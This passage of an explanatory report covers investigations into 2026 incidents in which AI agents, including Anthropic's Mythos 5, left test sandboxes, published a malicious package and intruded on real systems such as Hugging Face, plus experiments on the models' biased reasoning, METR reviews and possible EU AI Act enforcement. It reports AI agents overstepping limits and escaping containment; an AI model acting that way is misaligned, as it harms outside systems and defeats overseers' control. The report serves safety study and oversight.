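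Anthropic changed its assessment in September. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. The revision is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product.

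The main evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise signs that the systems were real, but rarely did so once it had committed to a plan.

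In another experiment, Anthropic edited the record just before the model decided to publish the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it still acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted mainly because it falsely believed the internet wasn't real, the second share should have fallen.

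When Anthropic added a completely unambiguous line stating that the model was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route. These experiments have limits, since another model simulated the outside systems' responses and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

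Differences between models also count against a purely operational explanation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The environment was the same, so the gap must come from the models. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

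AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the agents' behaviour "to some degree", but doesn't think they fully explain it. It says GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Pinsent Masons, that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the models' power.

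Both explanations can be true, since either a closed connection or a better-behaved model would have prevented the intrusions in Anthropic's tests. But an environment boundary should hold whatever the model does, so the missing isolation would have been a failure even if the models had behaved perfectly. AISI likewise concludes that good containment should not depend on the model's compliance.

Some tests can't rely on isolation. Irregular argues that fully testing a model's hacking abilities requires internet access, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for such access. If evaluators keep the connection open, they have to rely on stated limits, live monitoring and the model's own conduct. AISI now plans finer controls that would allow only some connections, and it will require a justification each time it grants access.

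### Outside reviews and the European Commission

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations involved. The OpenAI case has had the most outside scrutiny so far. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on it on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

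Six days is short for this kind of work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement lasts for an initial eight weeks, which Anthropic and METR can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by 6 December 2026. AISI also plans a review by METR, but was still deciding its scope when it published its report. Until these reviews appear, Anthropic's explanation of its models' behaviour rests mainly on its own experiments, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript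 so that others can check part of the analysis.

In October, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for more information about the intrusions, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg coverage cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

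It is unclear whether the Act applies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asked whether it covers models that get out of a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed its reach. The Act exempts research, and the intrusions happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources think the intrusions could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
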